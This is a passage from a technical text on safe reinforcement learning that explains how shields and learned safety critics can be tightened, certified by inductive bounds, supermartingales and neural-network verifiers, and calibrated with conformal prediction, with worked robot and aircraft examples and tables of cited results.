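A designer can compensate for critic error by subtracting it from the limit. A shield that admits an action only if $\hat\rho(s_t,a_t)\le\epsilon_t-\eta$ guarantees a true risk of at most $\epsilon_t$, and the term $T\eta$ disappears from the bound. RECREG does this with its model error $\epsilon'$. For a constraint on the whole policy, the designer replaces the limit $d$ with $d-\eta$. ProSh can start with a budget $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ below the limit, which covers its error term.

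This works only if $\eta$ bounds the error, including for actions chosen because their scores are low and in states that the tightened policy visits. Conformal methods can estimate $\eta$ from samples under certain conditions. The backup policy must also be safe enough, because it takes over whenever the shield rejects an action.

Even when $\eta$ is correct, tightening the threshold can make the shield reject actions whose true risk is within $\epsilon_t$. If the critic can also overstate risks by up to $\eta$, the shield is guaranteed to admit an action only if its true risk is at most $\epsilon_t-2\eta$. When $\eta$ is larger than $\epsilon_t$, the threshold is negative and the shield rejects every action, even one with no risk. The robot with 200 steps and a critic error of 0.01 would have a threshold of −0.00975, so the backup policy would always control it. The same error in a policy-level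 constraint only lowers the limit from 5% to 4%.

The delivery robot makes two decisions per run, so a 1% limit gives each decision a budget of 0.005. The critic measures risk under the safest policy, so the short way has a true risk of 0.002, and driving through the room has a risk of 0 for a dry robot. In the table, the critic's scores can be wrong by up to $\eta$ in either direction but are never negative.

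| Critic error $\eta$ | Tightened threshold | Short way from the hall | Through the room when dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | Always admitted | Always admitted |
| 0.002 | 0.003 | Depends on the score | Always admitted |
| 0.003 | 0.002 | Depends on the score | Depends on the score |
| 0.005 | 0 | Only with a score of 0 | Only with a score of 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.005 | Never admitted | Never admitted |

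In the wet corridor, the shield rejects both routes at every error level in the table, and the backup policy drives around the room. The guarantee holds in every row, but in the last row the robot always takes the long way and always drives around, so it gains nothing from the task policy.

Tightening can also leave no acceptable policy when the limit applies to the whole run. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw many possible versions of the system's dynamics from a statistical model and require the policy to satisfy a tightened cost limit in all of them. With enough samples, at least one is likely to be within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics. The limit falls from $d$ to $d-\Delta_\zeta$, where

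$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost of one step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. One factor of $T$ comes from model errors accumulating over the run, as in the simulation lemma. The other comes from the total cost of a run, which can reach $TC_{\max}$. With 200 steps, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1, the tightening is $800{,}000\,\zeta$. It stays below the cost of one unsafe step only if the closest sample is within about a millionth of the true dynamics.

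The proof therefore assumes that some policy already has a cost well below the limit under every initially plausible version of the dynamics. The tightening must be smaller than this slack, or there may be no policy that satisfies the tightened limit. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples than the theory requires were enough in practice. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, their method satisfied the constraint at every iteration, while a version that checked only the average model violated it on both. They also tested a neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car that had to avoid a stack of tyres. This version stayed safe throughout, and using only the average of its critics led to higher collision costs during training.

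A single $\eta$ for all states can be needlessly strict, since it applies the largest error everywhere. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a range for each transition probability, and the shield calculates the worst case within these ranges. If all the ranges contain the true probabilities with confidence $1-\delta$, the safety guarantee holds for the real system with the same confidence. This confidence covers all states and steps together, so the designer does not have to divide $\delta$ among the steps.

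The difference is large for the delivery robot. Suppose the designer estimates that the short way makes it wet with probability $0.10\pm0.03$, and that a wet robot driving around the room drifts in with probability $0.02\pm0.01$. Getting 95% confidence in each range takes roughly 400 trips by the short way and 750 drives around the room by a wet robot. The simulation lemma with $\alpha=0.03$ and two steps gives a possible error of 0.06, so a shield that subtracts this from its budget of 0.005 rejects everything. The worst case within the ranges is $0.13\times0.03=0.0039$, which is below the budget, so a shield that uses this figure can admit the short way.

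## Proving that a learned critic errs on the safe side

If the critic overestimates risk, the shield may reject an action it could have admitted, and the robot loses some reward. The safety guarantee still holds even if some scores are 0.3 too high, as long as none are too low. If the critic underestimates risk, the shield may admit an action that exceeds the risk budget. Even if no score is more than 0.01 too low, the robot can still fail in most of its 200-step runs.

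Cautious training makes a critic understate the risk less often, but it does not prove that the critic never does. The true risk is unknown, so a proof cannot compare the critic with it directly. The proof can instead use an inequality that involves only the critic and one step of the dynamics.

### An inductive upper bound

Let $U$ be a function that gives each state a number. Under a policy $\pi$, suppose that

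1. $U(s)\ge0$ in every state,
2. $U(s)\ge1$ in every unsafe state, and
3. $U(s)\ge\mathbb{E}_\pi[U(s')\mid s]$ in every other state.

Then the violation probability $\rho^\pi(s)$ is at most $U(s)$ everywhere.

The proof counts steps. Let $\rho_n(s)$ be the probability of a violation within $n$ steps. For $n=0$ it is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so the first two conditions give $\rho_0\le U$. Now suppose that $\rho_n\le U$ in every state. For any state that is not unsafe,

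$$\rho_{n+1}(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho_n(s')\mid s]\le\mathbb{E}_\pi[U(s')\mid s]\le U(s)$$

In unsafe states, $\rho_{n+1}$ is 1, which is also at most $U$. The bound therefore holds for every $n$, and $\rho_n$ rises to $\rho^\pi$ as $n$ grows.

The proof needs no discount factor and holds however far $U$ lies above the true risk, so it covers even $U=1$ everywhere. The undiscounted Bellman equation has solutions other than the true risk, which are a problem for training, but any solution with values between 0 and 1 is a valid upper bound on that risk.

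Without the first condition, a critic can satisfy the third and still understate the risk. Suppose a state leads to failure or to a safe end with equal probability, and the network outputs −1 for the safe end. The average next value is $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-1)=0$, so a score of 0 for the state satisfies the third condition even though the risk is 50%.

The delivery robot's task is small enough to check by hand. Its policy here is to take the short way, drive through the electrical room when dry, and drive around it when wet.

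| State | True risk | Candidate $U$ | Average of $U$ one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry corridor | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Wet corridor | 0.02 | 0.05 | $0.02\times1+0.98\times0=0.02$ |
| Hall | 0.002 | 0.01 | $0.1\times0.05+0.9\times0.001=0.0059$ |

Every condition holds when $U=1$ for a wet robot in the room. The candidate's estimate of the risk in the hall is five times the true value, but it is enough to prove that the policy breaks the rule in at most 1% of runs.

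Changing the wet corridor's value to 0.015 would bring it closer to the true risk, but the check would fail because $0.02>0.015$. Lowering the hall's value to 0.004 also makes the check fail, since $0.0059>0.004$, even though 0.004 is still above the true risk, so a failed check does not show that a bound is false. With the hall at 0.004, lowering the wet corridor's value to 0.03 makes the check pass, because $0.1\times0.03+0.9\times0.001=0.0039<0.004$.

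Hamel-De le Court and colleagues name three algorithms that compute tight bounds of this kind for finite models: interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration. None is clearly the fastest overall.

### The counterpart for margins

A margin critic errs on the safe side when its values are too low. Let $W$ be a candidate margin and $\ell(s)$ the present distance from the edge of the safe region. In a deterministic system, two conditions are enough: $W(s)\le\ell(s)$ in every state, and some action leads to a state $s'$ with $W(s')\ge W(s)$. If the controller always takes such an action, $W$ never falls, so

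$$\ell(s_t)\ge W(s_t)\ge W(s_0)$$

at every later step. A positive value at the start proves that the system can stay safe. If there are disturbances, the second condition has to hold for the worst one.

Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a wall, drives at $v$ metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so its true margin is $d-v^2/10$. A cautious engineer might assume braking of only 4 m/s² and use $W=d-v^2/8$. Under full braking, $d$ shrinks at rate $v$ while $v^2/8$ shrinks at rate $1.25v$, so $W$ rises and passes the check. At 10 m/s and 15 metres from the wall, $W$ is 2.5 metres, while the true margin is 5 metres.

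An engineer who assumes braking of 6 m/s² would use $d-v^2/12$. At 10 m/s and 9 metres from the wall, this gives a margin of about 0.7 metres, but the car will hit the wall. The check detects the error at any positive speed, because the candidate's value falls at rate $v/6$ even under full braking.

In continuous time, the true margin solves a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. A function that satisfies the corresponding inequalities, called a subsolution, never exceeds the true margin.

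### Certificates for noisy systems and temporal logic

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. An inductive upper bound is a supermartingale when followed along a run until a violation. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, use such a function to bound the probability that a system ever leaves a chosen region, which they call a stochastic invariant.

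The method also works when the states are too numerous for a table. In one of their examples, a gambler with no upper limit on coins wins one with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49 at each step, and stops when the coins run out. Starting with 10 coins, the gambler goes broke with probability 0.67. A formula that satisfies the inequality for every number of coins below 50 shows that the gambler reaches 50 with probability at most 0.38. A second function, 50 minus the number of coins, falls by 0.02 per step on average and is never negative before the gambler reaches 50, so the gambler cannot stay between 1 and 49 forever. Together, the two functions prove that the gambler goes broke with probability at least 0.62. Replacing 50 with 100 raises this bound to about 0.66.

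A safety rule needs only the first kind of function, computed on the product of the MDP and the automaton for bad prefixes. Rules that also require progress need both kinds. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) gave the first such certificate that covers all of LTL. It uses pairs of conditions of the form "if $A$ happens infinitely often, so does $B$", for example "battery low" and "at the charger". The certificate is a non-negative function that falls by at least a fixed amount on average whenever $A$ holds without $B$, and may rise only when $B$ holds. If $A$ kept happening and $B$ stopped, the function would eventually become negative, which is impossible.

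That certificate proves that the system satisfies the formula with probability 1. The 2025 method extends it to other probabilities by adding a stochastic invariant, a region where the system stays with probability at least $p$. If the system almost surely satisfies the formula when it stays in that region, it satisfies the formula with probability at least $p$ overall. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) develops another certificate for the same class of formulas and tests it on random walks. Both methods search for polynomial certificates, which limits the systems they can handle.

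Reinforcement learning might supply certificates for larger systems. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that if a policy already satisfies the formula with probability 1, then with a suitable reward, $1/(1-\gamma)$ minus its value function is a valid certificate. One version of the result also requires the expected time to the next rewarded state to be at most some $\bar H$ wherever the certificate has to decrease. The guaranteed decrease per step is then $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\bar H-1}$.

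A learned value function would have to be very accurate to preserve that fall. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\bar H=100$, the guaranteed fall is 0.0037. An error of $e$ in each value can reduce the fall by $2e$, so errors must stay below about 0.0018, while the values range up to 100. Abate and colleagues avoided this problem in their gridworld experiments by solving the Bellman equations instead of learning the values.

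*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains neural certificates for noisy continuous-time systems that must reach a goal before entering an unsafe region. If the certificate's value is at least $\beta$ throughout the unsafe region, the system succeeds with probability at least $1-1/\beta$. For example, $\beta = 100$ guarantees a probability of at least 99%.

### Checking every state of a neural network

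A computer can check a table row by row, but a neural network over continuous states has infinitely many inputs. Sampling may miss a small region where the inequality fails, so a proof needs a solver that checks whole regions at once.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes the network as a formula and searches for an input that violates the inequality. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) works for piecewise linear networks, such as those with ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. MILP represents each unit's on-or-off state with a binary variable. A network with 64 such units can have up to $2^{64}$ on-off patterns, though far fewer usually occur.

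*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach. To prove that an expression is positive on a box of states, the tool computes a linear function that lies below the expression throughout the box. If the linear function's minimum on the box is positive, the proof for that box is complete. Otherwise the tool splits the box and tries again on the smaller boxes, where the bounds are tighter. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Li and colleagues argue that SMT and MILP scale poorly because they make little use of such hardware.

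The tool may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) explains that the result is then "unknown", which a designer has to treat as a failed check.

### CARe's loop of training and checking

In CARe, Solanki and colleagues use the SMT solver dReal to bound a margin network's error. dReal searches for a state where the error at the final time exceeds $\epsilon_1$ or the residual of the differential equation exceeds $\epsilon_2$. If it finds such a counterexample, training resumes with 10% of the samples drawn near it. The loop ends when dReal proves that none exists. Because dReal works with a small numerical tolerance, a reported counterexample may be false, but a proof that there is none is valid.

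This proves the error bound given earlier, $\epsilon=\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2(T-t)$. The bound applies in both directions, so a state is certainly safe if its learned margin is above $\epsilon$ and certainly unsafe if the margin is below $-\epsilon$, while states in between remain undecided.

Solanki and colleagues demonstrated the loop on a point moving along a line with controlled acceleration. The network had one hidden layer of 16 neurons.

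| Attempted error bound | Retraining beforehand | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s (initial training) | 1,367 s | Proved |
| 0.27 | None | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Proved |
| 0.243 | None | 5,537 s | Proved |
| 0.2187 | None | 237 s | Counterexample |

Further training could not bring the loss below 0.2187, so 0.243 was the best proved bound. This bound is loose because the function describing the initial set only goes down to −0.5 at its centre. For a system with two state variables, the solver ran for about 2.7 hours in total, mostly on the three proofs. Deeper or wider networks make the formulas harder to solve.

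### Verified value functions on nine tasks

In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) can handle larger systems because they prove less about the network than a bound on its error. They prove only that if the network classifies a state as safe, that state satisfies the constraint and the policy's next state is also classified as safe. The policy therefore never violates the constraint when it starts from such a state.

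Training starts with the discounted margin equation, which tends to classify too many states as safe. A fast gradient-based search then finds counterexamples in batches, and the network trains on them. Once this search finds almost none, an MILP solver either proves both conditions or returns another counterexample.

Yang and colleagues had to solve three problems to make this practical:

- The fast search tended to get stuck near the edge of the safe set, where the counterexamples are. They made it turn and follow the edge.
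- Training on counterexamples shrank the safe set, in some cases to nothing. They added a term that brings back states from which the policy enters the set in one step without violating the constraint.
- The solver could take over two hours on a small network with four state variables. They trained the network to use similar on-off patterns for neighbouring states, which leaves fewer patterns to check.

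Their benchmark, Cersyve-9, has nine tasks with two to six state variables, and the method produced a verified network for each. These are five of them:

| Task | State variables | Training on counterexamples | Solver calls | Final proof | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 1 | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 4 | 55 s | 1 | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 83 s | 1 | 172 s | 40% |
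| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 2 | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 15 | 5.5 s | 40% |

The robot arm has the most state variables but one of the shortest final proofs, because its dynamics are linear. The hard part was finding counterexamples. The arm's verified network classifies as safe only 40% of the states from which the policy is actually safe. On the robot dog, an earlier unverified network classified a starting state as safe, but the run from that state broke the constraint. The verified network classified every state on that run as unsafe.

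The MILP solver requires piecewise linear functions, so Yang and colleagues replaced nonlinear dynamics and constraints in seven of the nine tasks with neural networks fitted to data. The proofs for those tasks apply to the fitted models, so a real robot dog that moves differently from its model could still violate the constraint. They chose MILP because it can outperform more advanced verifiers on networks this small. Li and colleagues' criticism of MILP applies mainly to larger networks.

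### ConDR: training towards a subsolution

DeepReach, introduced in 2020, trains a neural network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at random points and can handle more state variables than a grid can. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves that the network's output converges to the true margin if the largest error in the equation goes to zero. Training never brings this error to zero, and DeepReach's loss penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network can easily overstate the margin.

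Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, change the network and the loss so that errors fall mostly on the safe side. Let $\tau$ be the time remaining and $\ell(x)$ the present margin. ConDR's network has the form

$$\hat M(\tau,x)=\ell(x)-\tau\,\text{softplus}\big(N(\tau,x)\big)$$

where $N$ is an ordinary network and softplus is a function whose output is always positive. The learned margin therefore never exceeds the present one, whatever the network's weights, and equals it when no time remains.

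The other condition for a subsolution concerns the residual

$$r=\frac{\partial\hat M}{\partial\tau}-H$$

where $H$ is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise $\hat M$ by moving the system, against the worst disturbance. If $r\le0$ everywhere, the controller can keep the learned margin from falling as time passes, as in the car example. ConDR aims for a residual of $-\epsilon$ instead of zero, so that small training errors leave it negative. Its loss has three parts:

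$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,r+\epsilon\}\big]+1.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{|r+\epsilon|,\;\ell-\hat M\}\big]+0.15\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,-(r+\epsilon)\}\big]$$

The first term penalises only residuals above $-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.02$, a residual of −0.005 adds 0.015 to the loss even though it meets the condition for a subsolution.

On its own, this term would allow the network to classify everything as unsafe, since a margin that is far too low can have a very negative residual. The second term prevents this because it is small only where the residual is close to $-\epsilon$ or the learned margin is close to the present one. At least one of these conditions holds at every point of the intended solution. The third term also discourages overly negative residuals, but with about a seventh of the first term's weight.

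Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the shifted problem lies below the true margin by at most $\epsilon\tau$. With $\epsilon=0.02$ and a horizon of $\tau=1$, that bound is 0.02. In their aircraft tests, a collision means coming within 0.25.

A corollary covers the error that remains because a trained network is not the exact solution. If the residual is at most $\delta$ everywhere, then $\hat M-\delta\tau$ is a subsolution, because subtracting $\delta\tau$ lowers the residual by $\delta$. Every truly unsafe state therefore has a learned margin of at most $\delta T$, where $T$ is the horizon, so a designer can treat all states with $\hat M\le\delta T$ as unsafe. This requires only an upper bound on the residual, whereas CARe requires bounds in both directions.

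The experiments compare ConDR with DeepReach and MADR, which adds training labels from simulated runs against an adversary. In Air3D, one aircraft evades another, and three variables describe their relative position and heading. Air6D is the same game with six variables. Accurate solutions are available for both.

| Misclassified states | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, unsafe states classified as safe | 0.22% | 2.66% | 0.09% |
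| Air3D, safe states classified as unsafe | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.71% |
| Air6D, unsafe states classified as safe | 1.23% | 1.96% | 0.06% |
| Air6D, safe states classified as unsafe | 0.32% | 0.40% | 0.65% |

On Air3D, four of ConDR's five training runs misclassified no unsafe states. The five-run average implies that the fifth misclassified about 0.45%, twice DeepReach's average, so the method does not always produce a conservative network.

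Givens and colleagues also used each network as a shield that takes control when the learned margin reaches zero. The next table gives the share of runs with a collision, followed by the share of steps on which the shield intervened. The aircraft started in states known to be safe, but the cars and the quadrotor may have started in states from which a collision was unavoidable.

| Test | No shield | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
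|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, simple pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6% / 5.4% | 9.0% / 5.3% | 0% / 5.5% |
| Air3D, learned pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% / 7.4% | 17.2% / 7.3% | 0.4% / 6.9% |
| Air6D, simple pursuer | 14.0% | 3.4% / 3.8% | 4.8% / 3.7% | 2.1% / 3.7% |
| Air6D, learned pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% / 6.0% | 11.3% / 6.0% | 7.8% / 6.2% |
| Three cars, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% / 5.2% | 12.2% / 5.2% | 4.2% / 5.2% |
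| Quadrotor, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% / 0.6% | 7.9% / 1.2% | 5.2% / 1.4% |

ConDR had the fewest collisions in every test and rarely intervened much more often than the other methods. It misclassified only 0.06% of unsafe states but still collided in 7.8% of the Air6D runs against the learned pursuer. This is probably because the shield also uses the network's slope to choose its evasive manoeuvre, and the slope can be wrong even where the classification is right.

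An experiment without the second and third loss terms shows how much the manoeuvre matters. The network classified every state as unsafe, so its margin was conservative everywhere and the shield was always in control. The aircraft collided in 34.8% of runs, about twice as often as with no shield.

Raising DeepReach's or MADR's threshold can also eliminate collisions on Air3D, but those shields then intervene 60% to 80% more often than ConDR's. When Givens and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so each network missed fewer than 1% of unsafe states, ConDR's unsafe set was 2% smaller than DeepReach's on Air3D and slightly larger on Air6D. ConDR's main advantage is therefore that its standard threshold of zero is already close to a good one.

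The corollary requires a bound on the residual at every state and time, but Givens and colleagues only estimate one from 200,000 random points, using a technique from conformal prediction. With 99.9% confidence, the residual is below $\delta$ on 99% of the sampled domain. It could be much larger on the remaining 1%, and a dangerous run may pass through that part. For the quadrotor, ConDR's residual was positive at 3% of the sampled points, compared with 49% for DeepReach, and $\delta$ was 0.158. This is good evidence that ConDR is more conservative than DeepReach, but it does not prove that the trained network is a subsolution. ConDR's networks have three layers of 512 neurons, which makes them far larger than the networks verified by CARe or by Yang and colleagues.

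### When the dynamics are uncertain

All these checks use a model of the dynamics, so an error in the model can invalidate the proof. Slack in the inequality provides some protection. Givens and colleagues prove that a network whose residual is at most $-\epsilon$ everywhere remains a subsolution when the model's value for $H$ is wrong by up to $\epsilon$. When they changed the aircraft's speeds without retraining, collision rates stayed about the same until the relative change reached roughly $\epsilon$, then rose.

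If the transition probabilities are known only as ranges, the inequality has to hold for the worst probabilities in those ranges. The candidate bound from the first table still satisfies it with the ranges used earlier for the delivery robot, $0.10\pm0.03$ for getting wet and $0.02\pm0.01$ for drifting into the room. In the wet corridor, the worst average is 0.03, below 0.05. In the hall, it is $0.13\times0.05+0.87\times0.001\approx0.0074$, below 0.01. If each range has 95% confidence, the 1% bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

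Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield on such a worst-case bound. A loose bound costs reward but not safety, as long as its value at the start stays within the permitted risk $p$. Let $g$ be the bound's largest excess over the exact worst-case risk, and let $b$ be its value at the start. If no run's total reward exceeds $B$ in absolute value, the best shielded policy loses at most

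$$2B\,\frac{g}{g+p-b}$$

compared with the best policy that is safe under every model in the ranges. For $p=0.05$ and $b=0.03$, an excess of 0.01 allows a loss of up to $0.67B$, and an excess of 0.001 allows up to about $0.10B$.

The probability ranges were learned from up to 20,000 samples per state and action in small environments such as Pacman. Shields based on these ranges met the safety requirement in the tests, while shields based on single probability estimates often missed it when samples were scarce. Each training run had only 15 test episodes, too few to measure small violation probabilities well, so the proof is stronger evidence than the tests. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could guarantee the required safety.

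## Calibrating a critic and its policy from samples

A proof has to cover every state the system could reach, so it requires a model of the dynamics and a network small enough for a solver. Sampling requires only a way to run the system and works for a network of any size, but its guarantee is statistical and allows a small share of errors, as in Givens and colleagues' check of ConDR's residual at random points. That share may be of states or of runs, and a critic that is accurate in 99% of states can still let a robot fail in far more than 1% of its runs.

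### Split conformal prediction for a critic

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to bound its next one. The split version measures those errors on data held out from training. Suppose a critic estimates the safety margin, in metres, that the backup policy will keep from a given state. A tester picks 199 states, lets the backup policy finish a run from each, and records the margin $M(s)$ that it actually kept. The score of a state is the amount by which the critic's estimate $\hat M(s)$ was too high:

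$$\text{score}(s)=\max\{0,\ \hat M(s)-M(s)\}$$

If the critic predicted a margin of 1 metre and the robot came within 0.7 metres of the hazard, the score is 0.3. If the robot stayed at least 1.5 metres away, the score is 0, because underestimating the margin does not endanger anyone.

For an error rate of 5%, the tester sorts the scores and takes the 190th smallest, $\hat q$. The rank for $n$ states and error rate $\alpha$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, which gives $200\times0.95=190$ here. The lowered critic is $\hat M(s)-\hat q$. With $\hat q=0.4$, a state counts as safe only if its estimate is above 0.4 metres.

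The rank comes from a symmetry argument. If a new state comes from the same source as the calibration states, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 190th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the top ten places, with probability 10/200, or 5%. This holds for any network and any distribution of its errors, but the 200 states must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Successive states of one run are not exchangeable, so the tester should take only one state from each run.

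The 95% is an average over random draws of both the calibration states and the new state. For a particular calibration set, the true error rate may be above or below 5%. With 199 states, it lies between about 2.7% and 7.7% for nine calibration sets out of ten. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% can use the 195th smallest score instead.

The guarantee also averages over easy and hard states. Suppose one state in ten lies near a hazard and the critic is accurate everywhere else. A 5% error rate then allows the lowered critic to overstate the margin in half of the states near the hazard, where accuracy matters most.

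The method suits margins better than violation probabilities, because a single run from a state shows whether a violation happened but not how likely it was. If 2% of runs fail, about four of the 199 outcomes are failures. A critic that always outputs zero then has about four scores of 1 and the rest are 0, so the 190th smallest score is 0 and the procedure would leave this useless critic unchanged.

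### Calibrating the switch and testing whole runs

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, apply the method in two stages. The first decides when the backup policy should take over:

1. They run the system with an uncalibrated switch, which hands control to the backup policy when the critic's estimate for the next state is zero or less. They take one random state from each run.
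2. From each of these states, they simulate the backup policy and compare the margin it achieves with the critic's estimate. The scores give the correction $\hat q$.
3. The final switch predicts the next state under the task policy's action. It allows the action if the lowered critic is positive there and otherwise uses the backup policy.

The second stage tests the resulting combination of task policy, switch and backup policy. The tester draws new starting states, runs the combination from each, and counts the runs with a violation.

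Step 2 calculates the achieved margin with the discounted recursion of Fisac and colleagues. The calibration therefore corrects the network's error but not the distortion from discounting, which can give a positive value to a state that leads to failure.

The test was a highway simulation with ten state variables. A car had to overtake a slower vehicle within 200 steps, avoid an oncoming one and stay on the road. Its task policy drove down the middle without avoiding other vehicles. Tabbara and colleagues trained five critics that differed only in their random initial weights, each with its own backup policy, and calibrated them on 10,000 states at an error rate of 6%. They tested each version in 50 runs. The road is two of the simulator's distance units wide, and the corrections are in tenths of a unit.

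| Controller | Correction $\hat q$ | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | – | 46% |
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Ensemble, choosing a backup policy at every step | – | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeping the backup policy it first chose | – | 6% |

All five critics had the same nominal coverage, yet their violation rates ranged from 2% to 22%. The larger a critic's correction, the higher its violation rate. A large correction therefore indicated a bad critic here, and subtracting it did not make that critic as safe as the others.

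The ensemble allows the task policy's action if at least one of the five lowered critics is positive. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy of the critic with the highest lowered value. It did better than its average member, which violated constraints in about 8% of runs, but worse than critic 3. An ensemble of only critics 1 and 2 failed in 12% of runs, compared with 8% for critic 1 alone. The advantage of the five-critic ensemble is that nobody has to know beforehand which critic is good.

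Taking the highest of several lower bounds also weakens the guarantee. Each bound may be too high in 6% of states, so the highest of five may be too high in up to 30%. Calibrating each member at 1.2% would keep the ensemble's error rate at or below 6%.

### Why calibrated states do not add up to a safe run

Calibrating the switch changes which states the system visits. Tabbara and colleagues collected their calibration states with the uncorrected switch, and they acknowledge that the corrected switch may produce a different distribution. They suggest that this explains critic 2's results. This critic's large correction makes the backup policy take over while the car is still far from the other vehicles. The backup policy had rarely encountered such states in training and could behave unpredictably there. Lowering the error rate $\alpha$, which makes the switch more cautious, did not steadily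 reduce violations either, although 50 runs per setting are too few to show a clear trend.

Run length is a separate problem. Even if the visited states matched the calibration states, a 6% error rate would mean an average of 12 overstated margins in a 200-step run. Many would be harmless, because the true margin can be smaller than the estimate and still be positive. But the guarantee does not rule out one harmful error in every run. Small errors at each step can add up to a large risk for a shield in a similar way.

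One remedy is to calibrate whole runs. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) do this for a learned dynamics model in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They use conformal prediction to put a region around each predicted state that should contain the real one, then check whether any region overlaps the unsafe states. A simple way to cover a whole 50-step run with 90% probability is to allow each step an error rate of 0.2%, so that the rates add up to 10%. With 1,000 calibration runs, the region at each step then has to be as wide as the 999th smallest error, which makes it sensitive to outliers.

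The alternative gives each run a single score, its largest weighted prediction error over all steps. One 90% quantile of these scores covers the whole run. Ma and colleagues used 100 of the 1,000 runs to choose the weights and the rest to find the quantile. In most of their environments, the two approaches gave nearly the same result because the trained systems' errors were similar at every step.

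They then checked the regions from $N=2{,}000$ new starting states. If a share $v$ of these passes the check, their lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

$$\Big(v-\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

With their settings of $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is only 83% even if every starting state passes. The formula also assumes 90% coverage from each starting state, while standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. The method is more useful for training, because it shows at which step a run might become unsafe, so the policy can learn to avoid this. On a cart-pole balancing task, policies trained this way had a high guaranteed probability of safety for 50 steps or more. None of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

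Another remedy is to keep calibrating while the system runs. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare each of the critic's estimates with a new target calculated from the next state. The switch becomes more cautious after an error and less cautious after a correct estimate. Over $T$ steps, the share of errors differs from the target rate by at most

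$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda}{\lambda T}$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the initial error rate and $\lambda$ controls how fast the switch adapts. This holds even if the states are not exchangeable. With $\alpha_1=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the difference is at most 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but can be 17 points after 100.

However, the target also depends on the critic's estimate for the next state, so a critic that overstates the margin by a similar amount at every step produces few errors until the robot is already near the hazard. The guarantee therefore does not limit real violations. In a simulated driving task, the car spent 140 of every 1,000 steps in states that the critic rated unsafe with a fixed threshold, and between 20 and 54 with the adaptive threshold, depending on the target rate. It reached about one goal per run with either threshold, compared with six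 under the task policy alone.

### Testing the final policy directly

The simplest way to find out how often a policy fails is to run it. Suppose a tester fixes the complete policy, including its switch and backup policy, and starts $N$ independent runs from the conditions expected in use. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no violation would be $0.99^N$. That chance first falls below 5% at $N=299$, so 299 runs without a violation support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

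Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. If $k$ of $N$ samples fail, the violation rate is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$ as long as

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta$$

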